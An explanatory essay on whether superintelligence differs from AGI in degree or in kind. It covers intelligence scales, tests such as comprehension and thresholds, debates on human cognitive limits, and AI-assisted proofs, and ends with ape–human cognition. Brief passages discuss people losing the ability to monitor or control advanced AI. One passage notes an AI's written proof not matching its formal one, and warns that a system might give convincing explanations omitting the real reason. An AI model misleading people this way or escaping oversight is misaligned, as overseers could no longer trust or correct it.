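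Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built a scale on which every difference is one of degree:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Υ is the intelligence of an agent, π, defined as its success across all computable tasks, with simple tasks counting most. Each μ is an environment, meaning any task with rewards that a computer could simulate, and the sum runs over all of them. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

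Suppose there were only three tasks, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits, and so weights of 1/4, 1/8 and about 1/1,000. A specialist that is perfect at the 10-bit task and useless at the others scores 0.001. A mediocre generalist scores 0.21 if it earns 0.6 and 0.5 on the simpler tasks and nothing on the 10-bit task. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. AIXI is at the top of their scale. It is a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward, and no computer could run it exactly.

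Legg and Hutter's scale gives every agent, from a random one to AIXI, a single number, so on that scale a superintelligence can differ from an AGI only by scoring higher. This follows from how they built the scale and is not evidence about minds. The scale could even hide a large change in ability. A task that takes 30 bits to describe, about as much information as four characters of text, has a weight of roughly one billionth, so going from complete failure to perfection on it would barely change the score. Most research problems take far longer to describe and would have even smaller weights.

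Nobody can compute the score exactly, because nobody can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter also don't know where humans would fall on the scale. They suggest that humans may not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to justify the weights.

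"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems by how they compare with skilled adults. A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. Superintelligence, the top level, outperforms everyone on a wide range of tasks. It also includes tasks that people can't do at all, such as communicating with animals, so it may differ from the lower levels in more than degree. Morris and colleagues count doing these tasks as outperforming all humans, but acknowledge that the tasks differ qualitatively from human skills.

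Genewein and colleagues put AGI and superintelligence on a single continuum, inspired by Legg and Hutter's, but count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further, describing superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no collection of humans could.

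| Definition | What a superintelligence must exceed | A difference of degree by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* | Any one person, by far | Leaves it open |
| Bostrom | Humans in virtually all domains, greatly | Leaves it open |
| Legg and Hutter | A lower score on one scale | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues | All skilled adults on a wide range of tasks | Yes, except for tasks that no human can do |
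| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Any collection of people | No |

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom describes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in ways that speed doesn't explain.

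A mind running 1,000 times faster than a person's would do a year's thinking in under nine hours and thirty years' thinking in 11 days, but the rest of the world wouldn't speed up with it. Suppose a research project takes a person a year, with 90% of the time spent thinking and 10% spent waiting for cells to grow or parts to arrive. The fast mind would finish the thinking in about eight hours but still wait 37 days, so it would complete the project only about ten times faster. Genewein and colleagues list experiments that run in real time among the limits on any superintelligence.

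By definition, a human mind with enough time could reach any thought a speed superintelligence has. A speed superintelligence would therefore differ from a human mind only in degree, even if living alongside it would be strange.

Running many copies of an AI can have the same effect as running one faster. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute (hardware and better algorithms combined) grows tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of an AI for each one they can run today. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast, human-level AGIs would together be superintelligent, although no single one would be. Enough fast copies could meet even their own high bar for superintelligence. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years do 300,000 years of expert work. Doing it in one year would take 300 expert-level copies running 1,000 times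 faster than the human experts, if the work divides up perfectly.

Work can rarely be divided that well. AI copies could coordinate better than people, since they can share memories exactly, and an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee. But human groups also benefit from having members with different skills, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether near-identical models would gain as much from working together. Copies also share the same blind spots, and Hägele and colleagues found that averaging repeated attempts doesn't remove systematic errors.

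Bostrom thinks that quantity is a poor substitute for quality in some fields, such as fiction, where one great novelist can write a book that an office full of hacks could not. The repeated-sampling experiments by Brown and colleagues suggest that whether quantity can substitute for quality depends partly on whether anyone can check the result. Many attempts by a small model made up for a lot of its lower quality when there was a reliable checker, but added little otherwise.

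Making more attempts sometimes failed even when a checker could identify correct answers. The small Pythia models, for example, solved no competitive programming problems, and more attempts were not a practical way to close the gap. Developers closed it with larger networks and better training, which are ordinary ways of improving a language model.

Whether quality superintelligence differs in kind from AGI depends on what we let the AGI have more of. A gap in quality may remain if the AGI gets only more time and more copies of itself. If it also gets more parameters and training, the gap may close, which would make the difference one of degree in how the two systems were built. A quality superintelligence would differ in kind in the full sense only if no enlarged AGI could turn into it. Bostrom's definition allows for such a system but doesn't show that one is possible.

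Bostrom also separates what a system can do directly from what it can do by first building a better system. He argues that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, so all three can reach the same results in the long run. By that reasoning, people can reach those results too, provided they can build any of the three.

### Four tests of a difference in kind

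On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Their warning is about what people can understand, which is one of at least four tests behind claims about superintelligence.

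| Test | A superintelligence passes if | Claims that rest on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | it works in a way that no AGI does | Superintelligence will need a new AI paradigm |
| Reach | it solves problems that no amount of human time and help would solve | The definition in *Keep the Future Human*; the non-human skills in Morris and colleagues |
| Comprehension | people cannot follow its thoughts | Altman and Brockman's warning |
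| Threshold | some of its effects begin only above a certain level of ability | Good's "intelligence explosion" |

The mechanism test is easy to pass in ways that don't matter. Digital systems already differ from brains because developers can copy them exactly, pause them and move them to other computers. But an AGI would have these advantages too, so they don't distinguish superintelligence from AGI. A new design could also pass the test without being superintelligent, if it performed no better than an AGI. Morris and colleagues exclude mechanism from their definitions because they think what a system can do is easier to measure than how it does it, and more important for judging its impact. A new mechanism would matter most if it let a system do something that scaling up the old one could not.

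Taken literally, the reach test is almost impossible to pass, because people with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand, whether or not they understood it. They could also build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues rule out building one by limiting their imaginary experts to ten years and the technology of 2010. Such limits make the test usable, but they turn it back into a question of degree, because a larger group or one with a later deadline might succeed.

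Some striking claims don't meet this test. In November 2025, Altman said that people don't yet have a way to reason about AI that can finish work that would take one person centuries, according to Business Today's *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’* (2025). But 300 people might finish a three-century task in a year, if they can divide it up. An OpenAI policy report from April 2026 used a tougher comparison, in which superintelligence outperforms the smartest humans even when AI assists them, according to *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026). How hard that is depends on the assistant, and no system would qualify if the assistant were good enough.

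The comprehension test depends on the audience as well as the system. People can fail to follow a chain of reasoning because it is too long or because they can't grasp one of its steps. A proof with a million easy steps is too long for one reader to check, but a thousand readers could check a thousand steps each. Extra readers wouldn't help if nobody could grasp a certain step, however it was explained. Only the second case would be a difference in kind, and Altman and Brockman's sentence covers both cases.

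Altman and Brockman's proposal treats the boundary as movable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want to limit superintelligence's capabilities relative to people's, and that those limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman would track progress with perplexity, a continuous measure, but they don't name a value at which the first limit should apply. Nobody has shown which value, if any, corresponds to the point where people can no longer monitor models. People could also lose control of a system whose reasoning they can fully follow, because it acts too fast for them to check.

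Claims about thresholds require the least of the system itself. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass us at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design even better ones and leave human intelligence far behind (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Morris and colleagues likewise expect many existential risk concerns to arise at their top two levels.

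Something like a threshold can appear without any new kind of thinking. Suppose AIs work 1,000 times faster than people, but people still have to do a share of each project. If that share is 10%, projects go about 10 times faster. At 1% they go about 90 times faster, at 0.1% about 500 times, and at zero the full 1,000 times. Most of the speed-up comes from removing the last 1% of human work. An AGI that became slightly more reliable could therefore change the world abruptly while remaining the same kind of system. For someone preparing for the consequences, this test may matter more than the other three, but it provides the weakest evidence of a difference in kind.

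### Is intelligence one quantity?

Talk of higher and lower levels assumes that intelligence can be ranked. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't rank squirrels above or below us. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) makes the related point that people aren't general intelligences. We call a system "general" when it can do the range of things that matter to humans, which is only part of what a mind could do.

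On this view, a list of scores describes an AI agent better than a single score. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes scoring agents separately on families of ability such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, using the worst result in each family. If one agent is better at reasoning and another at memory, neither ranks above the other.

However, scores on different tests largely rise and fall together. Legg and Hutter report that psychologists widely agree that standard human intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing. AI benchmark scores are also correlated, which is why Epoch AI can combine so many benchmarks into one index. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* found that three dimensions captured about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores across a range of models, with the first capturing most of it.

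This is good evidence that one number can rank today's language models fairly well, but weaker evidence that intelligence is a single ability. AI scores could rise together because newer models have more compute and better data, which help with almost everything, much as children's shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age.

The correlation between models' scores also doesn't mean that people's scores follow the same pattern. Suppose three models score 20%, 50% and 80% on mathematics and 10%, 30% and 50% on visual puzzles. Their scores are perfectly correlated, so a single number can rank them without losing information. A person who scores 40% on mathematics and 95% on the puzzles is weaker than two of the models at mathematics but far better than all three at the puzzles, so no value of that number describes both of the person's scores.

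Kelly's objection counts more against the idea of a ladder than against superintelligence. A system that greatly exceeded people on every dimension would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, however many dimensions there are. Kelly's objection could even support a difference in kind. If intelligence consists of many separate abilities, a machine could have one that people lack altogether, rather than just more of a single quantity. Few of the non-human skills that Morris and colleagues mention are convincing examples, though. They suggest that an AI might communicate with animals by analysing patterns in their calls and body language, but human scientists with the same recordings and enough time might do that too.

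### Is there a single human level to cross?

If ability has several dimensions, a system can pass human level on some of them years before others, and this is already happening. Genewein and colleagues' examples of recent AI work include proving that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and porting a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks. Yet Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on only 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance jobs is judged at least as good as a professional's.

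With a score of 41.3%, the model is below a panel of specialists but may be well above any one person. The projects come from fields as different as architecture, animation and data analysis, and hardly anyone could do professional work in all of them. Progress has been fast, as the best agent scored only 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) shows another kind of unevenness, on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When the Google researchers required a model to be right on repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. Many of the failures must be inconsistent, because the stricter rule would have changed nothing if the models had always failed the same few questions. Five independent tries with a 97% chance of success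 each would also all be correct about 86% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it focuses on weak spots and probably makes AI look more uneven than a random sample of tasks would.

When a system performs unevenly across tasks, its level depends on what share of them must meet the standard. For example, an AI might perform at the 99.9th, 99th, 92nd, 60th and 20th percentiles of skilled adults on five equally important groups of tasks. On the scale in "Levels of AGI", it would be Exceptional if two of the five groups had to meet the standard, Expert if three did, Competent if four did, and only Emerging, the lowest AI level, if all five did. Morris and colleagues think the required share should be very high but probably not 100%, and they decline to name a figure.

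They also treat generality as either narrow or general, a criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose several levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. These levels describe an uneven system better, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

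AI's weak spots also change over time. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated frontier models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics, which is now among their greatest strengths. AI therefore reaches human level at different times for different skills, and the date of "AGI" depends largely on which of the later skills a definition includes.

Improving an ability that lags behind the others can still have a sudden effect. Suppose a job needs ten abilities, and an AI is 99.9% reliable at nine of them but only 30% reliable at the tenth. It completes the job about 30% of the time. Raising the tenth ability to 99% increases the completion rate to about 98%. An employer could mistake this for a new kind of system, though only the old system's weakest ability has improved.

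## Could a superintelligence understand things that people cannot?

A superintelligence could almost certainly understand things that people cannot in practice, because some arguments are too long or too intricate for anyone to take in during a lifetime. The comprehension test for a difference in kind depends on whether there is anything people could not understand even with unlimited time and help, which is much less clear. The physicist David Deutsch argues that there is nothing of this kind, while the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that there is at least one such thing. Neither has a proof, but in 2026 AI systems produced a lot of mathematics that people then had to work to understand, and people's progress in understanding it is some evidence about where the difficulty lies.

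### The universality argument

Deutsch makes his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Set out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. A general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. Some program could do everything that a mind does.
3. People can create any explanation that any mind could create.
4. So a superintelligence could think faster and remember more than people, but it could not understand anything that they could never understand.

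Alan Turing proved the first premise in 1936. He showed that one machine can imitate any other machine of the type he defined, if it has a description of that machine and enough memory. The second premise is a conjecture about physics and minds. Most computer scientists accept it, though the physicist Roger Penrose, for one, denies that it holds for human minds.

The third premise is also a conjecture, and the conclusion follows from it alone. The first two only make it more plausible, by showing that a simple machine can already compute anything that any machine can. Turing could prove his result because he had an exact definition of a program. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an explanation, so the third premise cannot be proved in the same way.

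Deutsch believes the third premise mainly because he thinks a limit on explanation would be arbitrary. The world would make sense only up to some boundary, and he compares believing in such a boundary to believing in the supernatural. If things beyond the boundary affected things on our side, our explanations here would fail too. This argument works well against a sharp boundary but less well against a gradual one, where explanations need more and more interacting parts until no person can manage them.

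Deutsch counts an AGI as a person. If he is right, an AGI could understand anything that a superintelligence could, and the two could differ only in speed and memory.

### What "in principle" leaves out

People can hold only about four items in mind at once, according to a 2001 review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan. They get around this limit by writing things down and by grouping items, as when a chess master sees a castled king and its pawns as a single item. But some explanations may not break into groups. If fifty quantities all affect one another, a person might check every step of an argument about them and never see why the conclusion holds.

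Deutsch answers that technology can supply the missing memory and speed. It can, but this makes the claim that people could understand whatever a superintelligence understands weaker than it sounds. If "people" includes people with unlimited additions to their brains, the claim comes close to saying that a superintelligence could understand what a superintelligence understands.

A similar objection comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues in detail that how efficiently a machine can compute something is more than a practical matter. One of its examples is a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. A machine using the table could pass for an intelligent speaker, but the table would not fit in the observable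 universe, so we learn little about minds from the fact that it could exist in principle.

Even a small problem can be solvable in principle but take far too long to solve in practice. Suppose a puzzle has n yes-or-no choices and the only method is to try all 2^n combinations. The table shows how long this would take a computer that tries 10¹⁸ combinations per second, and one a million times faster.

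| Choices | 10¹⁸ per second | 10²⁴ per second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 second | 1 millionth of a second |
| 80 | 2 weeks | 1 second |
| 100 | 40,000 years | 2 weeks |
| 120 | 42 billion years | 42,000 years |

The faster computer can handle only 20 more choices in the same time. On problems like this one, a person who could succeed "given enough time" may never have enough time. Raw speed would also help a superintelligence very little, while a better method would help it far more.

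Running a program is also different from understanding it. Someone who ran an 8-billion-parameter model by hand, at one operation per second without sleeping, would need about 500 years for each token. At the end they would have the model's answer but might not understand it. The philosopher John Searle used a similar example in 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.

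Searle argued that computers don't understand language, and many philosophers reply that the whole system could understand Chinese even if the man following the program does not. Even if they are right, the man still doesn't understand what he is writing. Turing's theorem therefore guarantees that people could reproduce a superintelligence's outputs, but not that they could follow its reasons.

### Cognitive closure

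McGinn set out the opposite view in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and people can grasp things that a monkey can't, so he sees no reason to rule out minds that can grasp things people can't.

McGinn's main example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why we have experiences. He argues that we can observe our experiences by looking inward, but not the brain, and that when we study the brain we find cells and chemicals but never experiences. He thinks that reasoning from either kind of observation only produces more concepts of the same sort, so we cannot discover the property that links them. That property might be quite ordinary, and another kind of mind might understand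 it easily.

The weak point in McGinn's argument is its claim about where concepts come from. Physicists built the concepts of curved spacetime and quantum fields from mathematics, not from closer observation, and kept them because they worked. McGinn would need to show that nobody could do the same for consciousness, and a few decades of failure are little evidence that it is impossible.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected instead that a monkey can't even understand questions about electrons, let alone answer them, whereas people have language, which lets them pose an unlimited range of questions. He argued that McGinn can't name a question that we understand but whose answer we couldn't understand. This shows that the analogy with monkeys is loose. But understanding a question doesn't guarantee that we could understand its answer, and nobody could name a question that people are unable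 to pose, even if such questions exist.

Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued in 2017 that McGinn's critics and defenders often fail to distinguish between being able to represent how something works, for instance with equations, and having an intuitive feel for it. Physicists can represent quantum mechanics extremely well, though many say it never feels natural. People could likewise be able to represent a superintelligence's ideas without having an intuitive feel for them.

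The disagreement between Deutsch and McGinn is hard to settle with evidence. Deutsch can say that people need more time if they fail to understand something for a century, and McGinn can say that any subject they do come to understand was never closed to them.

### Limits on any mind

Some problems would be unsolvable for a superintelligence too. Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. One could then write a program D that reads a program's text, uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if H predicts that it runs forever, and run forever if H predicts that it stops. H would be wrong either way, so H can't exist.

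A superintelligence could still settle many individual cases that people can't. But assuming a computer could run its mind, it couldn't have one method that settles every case.

Proofs have the same kind of limit. A computer can always check whether a fully written-out proof follows the rules, but for a rich enough branch of mathematics, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. Unverifiable World's *The Mathematician at the Wall* points out that this limit doesn't apply to all mathematics. In arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for example, a computer can prove or disprove every statement.

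Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. If a language has 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols. A computer can check almost instantly whether any one of them is a valid proof, but it could never try them all. The P versus NP problem is roughly whether a much quicker search always exists. One informal version, from *P vs. NP for Dummies*, is whether trying the possibilities one by one is sometimes essentially the best anyone can do. The problem is still unsolved.

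Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, so people can confirm some answers that only a superintelligence could find. But they may still not understand why those answers are right.

### Can experts learn what AlphaZero knows?

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it is a good place to look for ideas that people never had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in the numbers inside its network that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept a concept only if it differed from what human games contained and if a less trained version of the network could learn it from examples.

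Four top grandmasters then took part in a study. They first solved positions that illustrated the concepts, then saw the moves AlphaZero chose in those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better after seeing AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

The study had only four players, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and some of it may have come from practice. A bigger limitation is that the team kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the grandmasters saw only the more teachable of AlphaZero's concepts. They may also have learned to solve positions without being able to state the idea behind them. The study is good evidence that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but it gives little indication of how much.

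### What people have made of AI's proofs

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. It held that if one can undo such a map near every point, one can undo it everywhere. The counterexample fits in a few lines:

F(x, y, z) = (A, B, C), where  
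A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)  
B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)  
C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who knows school algebra can check that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can undo it everywhere. Checking that one can undo it near every point takes a longer but routine calculation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the day of the announcement, confirms the counterexample with a proof-checking program.

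The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture looked like a coincidence at first. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that 1,299 coefficients have to cancel for it to work. He then used little more than multiplication to retell the explanation that mathematicians had found. If someone makes the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) by multiplying a linear factor by a quadratic one, the product alone doesn't determine which of the three linear factors they used. But someone who already knows that the factor was close to t − 1 can identify it, because the other two are too far away.

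One can therefore undo the multiplication of polynomials locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. The remaining steps are to fix the scale of the factors and reduce the number of variables to three. One of these steps still relies on a calculation that happens to come out right, and Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes another approach. It explains which terms appear in the formula but leaves the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's approach produces the coefficients as well, so how mysterious the example looks depends a lot on which approach one starts from.

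People took a little longer to absorb the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can be given values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, like the times in the table above but possibly with a smaller exponent. In October 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each found a method whose worst-case time grows more slowly than exponentially.

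The first version of the proof was much harder than the idea required. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), published two days after OpenAI's announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed readers to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had both given up some of the method's speed to make the argument easier to follow. In late November Siggy (2026), a blogger with a physics PhD, published a rough outline in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, and a week later Cook (2026) reported a still simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

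The same result changed what theorists believe about 3-SAT, but in practice it doesn't make any real puzzle easier to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's method that achieves the announced speed differs from trying every possibility only when the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

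### How much of the Riemann proof do people understand?

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as random chance would allow. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula estimates their number to within about 1.1 million. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

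Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day, while experts normally need months to verify a major result (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the Lean code, two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

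Mathematicians have hardly begun to understand the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists three new AI-assisted results in order of how well people had understood them, and puts this one last. By 1 December there was enough to say about the proof for Jack Thorne to lecture on it to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). But Aaronson expects that people will probably take years to reconstruct the ideas (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

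The proof's length is clearly part of the problem. Reading the code at a line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about 140 years. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge put a written version at about 60,000 pages, after first joking that it would exceed 250,000. The length of a theorem's first proof is a poor guide to how short the best one will be, and Alpöge expects most of this one to turn out to be unnecessary.

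There are also hints that experts can understand the ideas in the proof. Tao's first look suggests that it uses much of the Langlands program, a network of deep links between number theory and other fields, along with arithmetic geometry (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Both subjects have human specialists. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in March Tao thought such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. As far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's deep search in chess.

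An earlier AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis is also encouraging, because human experts had worked through it by October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Some philosophers think a result shouldn't count as a proof until people fully understand it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and follow and that gives them insight. This dispute is about the word "proof", since the checks leave no reasonable doubt that the hypothesis is true. But it shows that people can now know that a theorem holds without knowing why, though the two usually came together when people wrote the proofs. Readability doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct, either. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis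 that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours.

### Why these cases can't settle the question

So far, people have understood AI's discoveries when someone found a shorter or better-organised version. The 1,299 cancellations became a remark about factors, and a hard algorithm became an elementary one. This is what Deutsch would expect, and it suggests that much of what seems impossible for us to understand is only badly presented. The Riemann proof isn't evidence for either side yet, because two weeks is too short to tell whether it is merely long or contains a step nobody could ever grasp.

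Even if mathematicians absorb all of it, the result may not carry over to far stronger systems. Claude learned mathematics from human writing, which helps explain why its proofs use human concepts. AlphaZero didn't learn chess from people, but chess is played on 64 squares under rules that people invented. A system that developed its own mathematics over the equivalent of thousands of years might use concepts that would take a person a lifetime to learn, and further concepts that build on those.

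People also chose the questions. The Jacobian conjecture, 3-SAT and the Riemann hypothesis were famous because mathematicians already understood what an answer would look like. If McGinn is right, we couldn't recognise an answer in the subjects that are closed to us, so those subjects would never appear on a list of solved human problems.

A superintelligence could know many things that no person knows, even if people were capable of understanding each one, because it could produce results faster than people can study them. By Torres's count, OpenAI released 377 results at once in October. If mathematicians could understand 100 such results a year and AI produced 1,000, the backlog would grow by 900 every year.

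AI could also explain its answers to people, and a stronger system might be a much better teacher than any human. But it would be hard to tell whether its explanation gave the actual reason an answer was right. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations came with a written proof and a Lean proof, and Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two don't correspond. Someone who read the written proof and saw that a computer had checked the theorem could wrongly conclude that it had checked the written argument. A far stronger system might give a simple explanation that convinces everyone but leaves out what made the answer right.

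## Was the step from ape to human one of degree or kind?

As far as anyone can measure, the human brain is a large primate brain, and evolution produced it in small steps. The consequences were so large that some psychologists still call the human mind different in kind from an ape's. Both sides of the argument about superintelligence therefore cite human evolution. One side stresses that a modest biological change led to language, science and technology, while the other stresses that the change was gradual and that much of what followed came from culture.

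In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that the mental gap between people and the highest animals was "immense", but "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He imagined an ape honestly admitting that it could plan a raid on a garden and crack nuts with a stone, but had never thought of shaping the stone into a tool, let alone solving a mathematical problem. His main evidence was that memory, curiosity, imitation and reason all appear in simpler forms in other animals. He suggested that abstract thought might be a by-product of other advanced abilities, which he attributed mainly to the long use of language. He also asked at what age a baby becomes capable of abstract thought, because nobody can identify the exact day.

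### Can animals reason about relations?

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that Darwin overlooked a break between animal and human minds. They say many animals can learn perceptible relations, such as one object being larger than another, but only people can reason about relations between relations, using the role each thing plays. A young child can see that a bird's nest is like a doghouse because both house an animal, although they look nothing alike.

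Psychologists often test this with a matching task. An animal that sees the pair AA should choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF should choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and even pigeons have passed some version of it. Penn and colleagues think an animal could pass just by judging how varied each display looks. One measure of variety is entropy, which is log₂ n for a display of n different icons. Entropy is therefore 4 for sixteen different icons, 1 for two different icons, and 0 for identical icons.

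In a 2001 experiment, Joël Fagot and colleagues taught two baboons and two people to match displays of 16 icons, then reduced the sample display to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons could still match identical icons, but performed at chance when the icons were different. That fits the entropy explanation, because the difference in entropy they had to detect had shrunk from 4 to 1.

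The best evidence for analogy in an ape came from a chimpanzee called Sarah, who completed analogies between geometric shapes. Later tests showed that she was counting how many features changed, so she treated a change of colour and shape as the same as a change of size and shading. She also judged that a key is to a padlock as a tin opener is to a tin, but nobody had replicated that result when Penn and colleagues wrote.

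The journal printed their article with more than twenty replies. In one, Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming pointed out that rhesus monkeys could tell identical pairs from different ones, but failed the matching task over thousands of trials. The monkeys should have passed if detecting variety were enough. Penn and colleagues answered that the task may need finer sensitivity or more processing than monkeys have. That is possible, but it makes their explanation harder to test.

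Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie thought that language explained more of the difference between apes and humans. In one study of five chimpanzees, only the four with earlier training in symbols passed the two-item task. Three-year-old children guess at random on a similar task, but do much better if the experimenter uses a word such as "double". Gentner and Christie thought the difference was one of degree, and that learning made it large.

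Part of the dispute is about words. Penn and colleagues accept that all biological differences are ultimately matters of degree. They use "discontinuity" to mean a large gap between what people and other living species can do. Gordon Burghardt compared such a gap to freezing, where a steady fall in temperature turns water into ice. After reading the replies, Penn and colleagues conceded that "Darwin's Triumph" would have been a better title for their paper.

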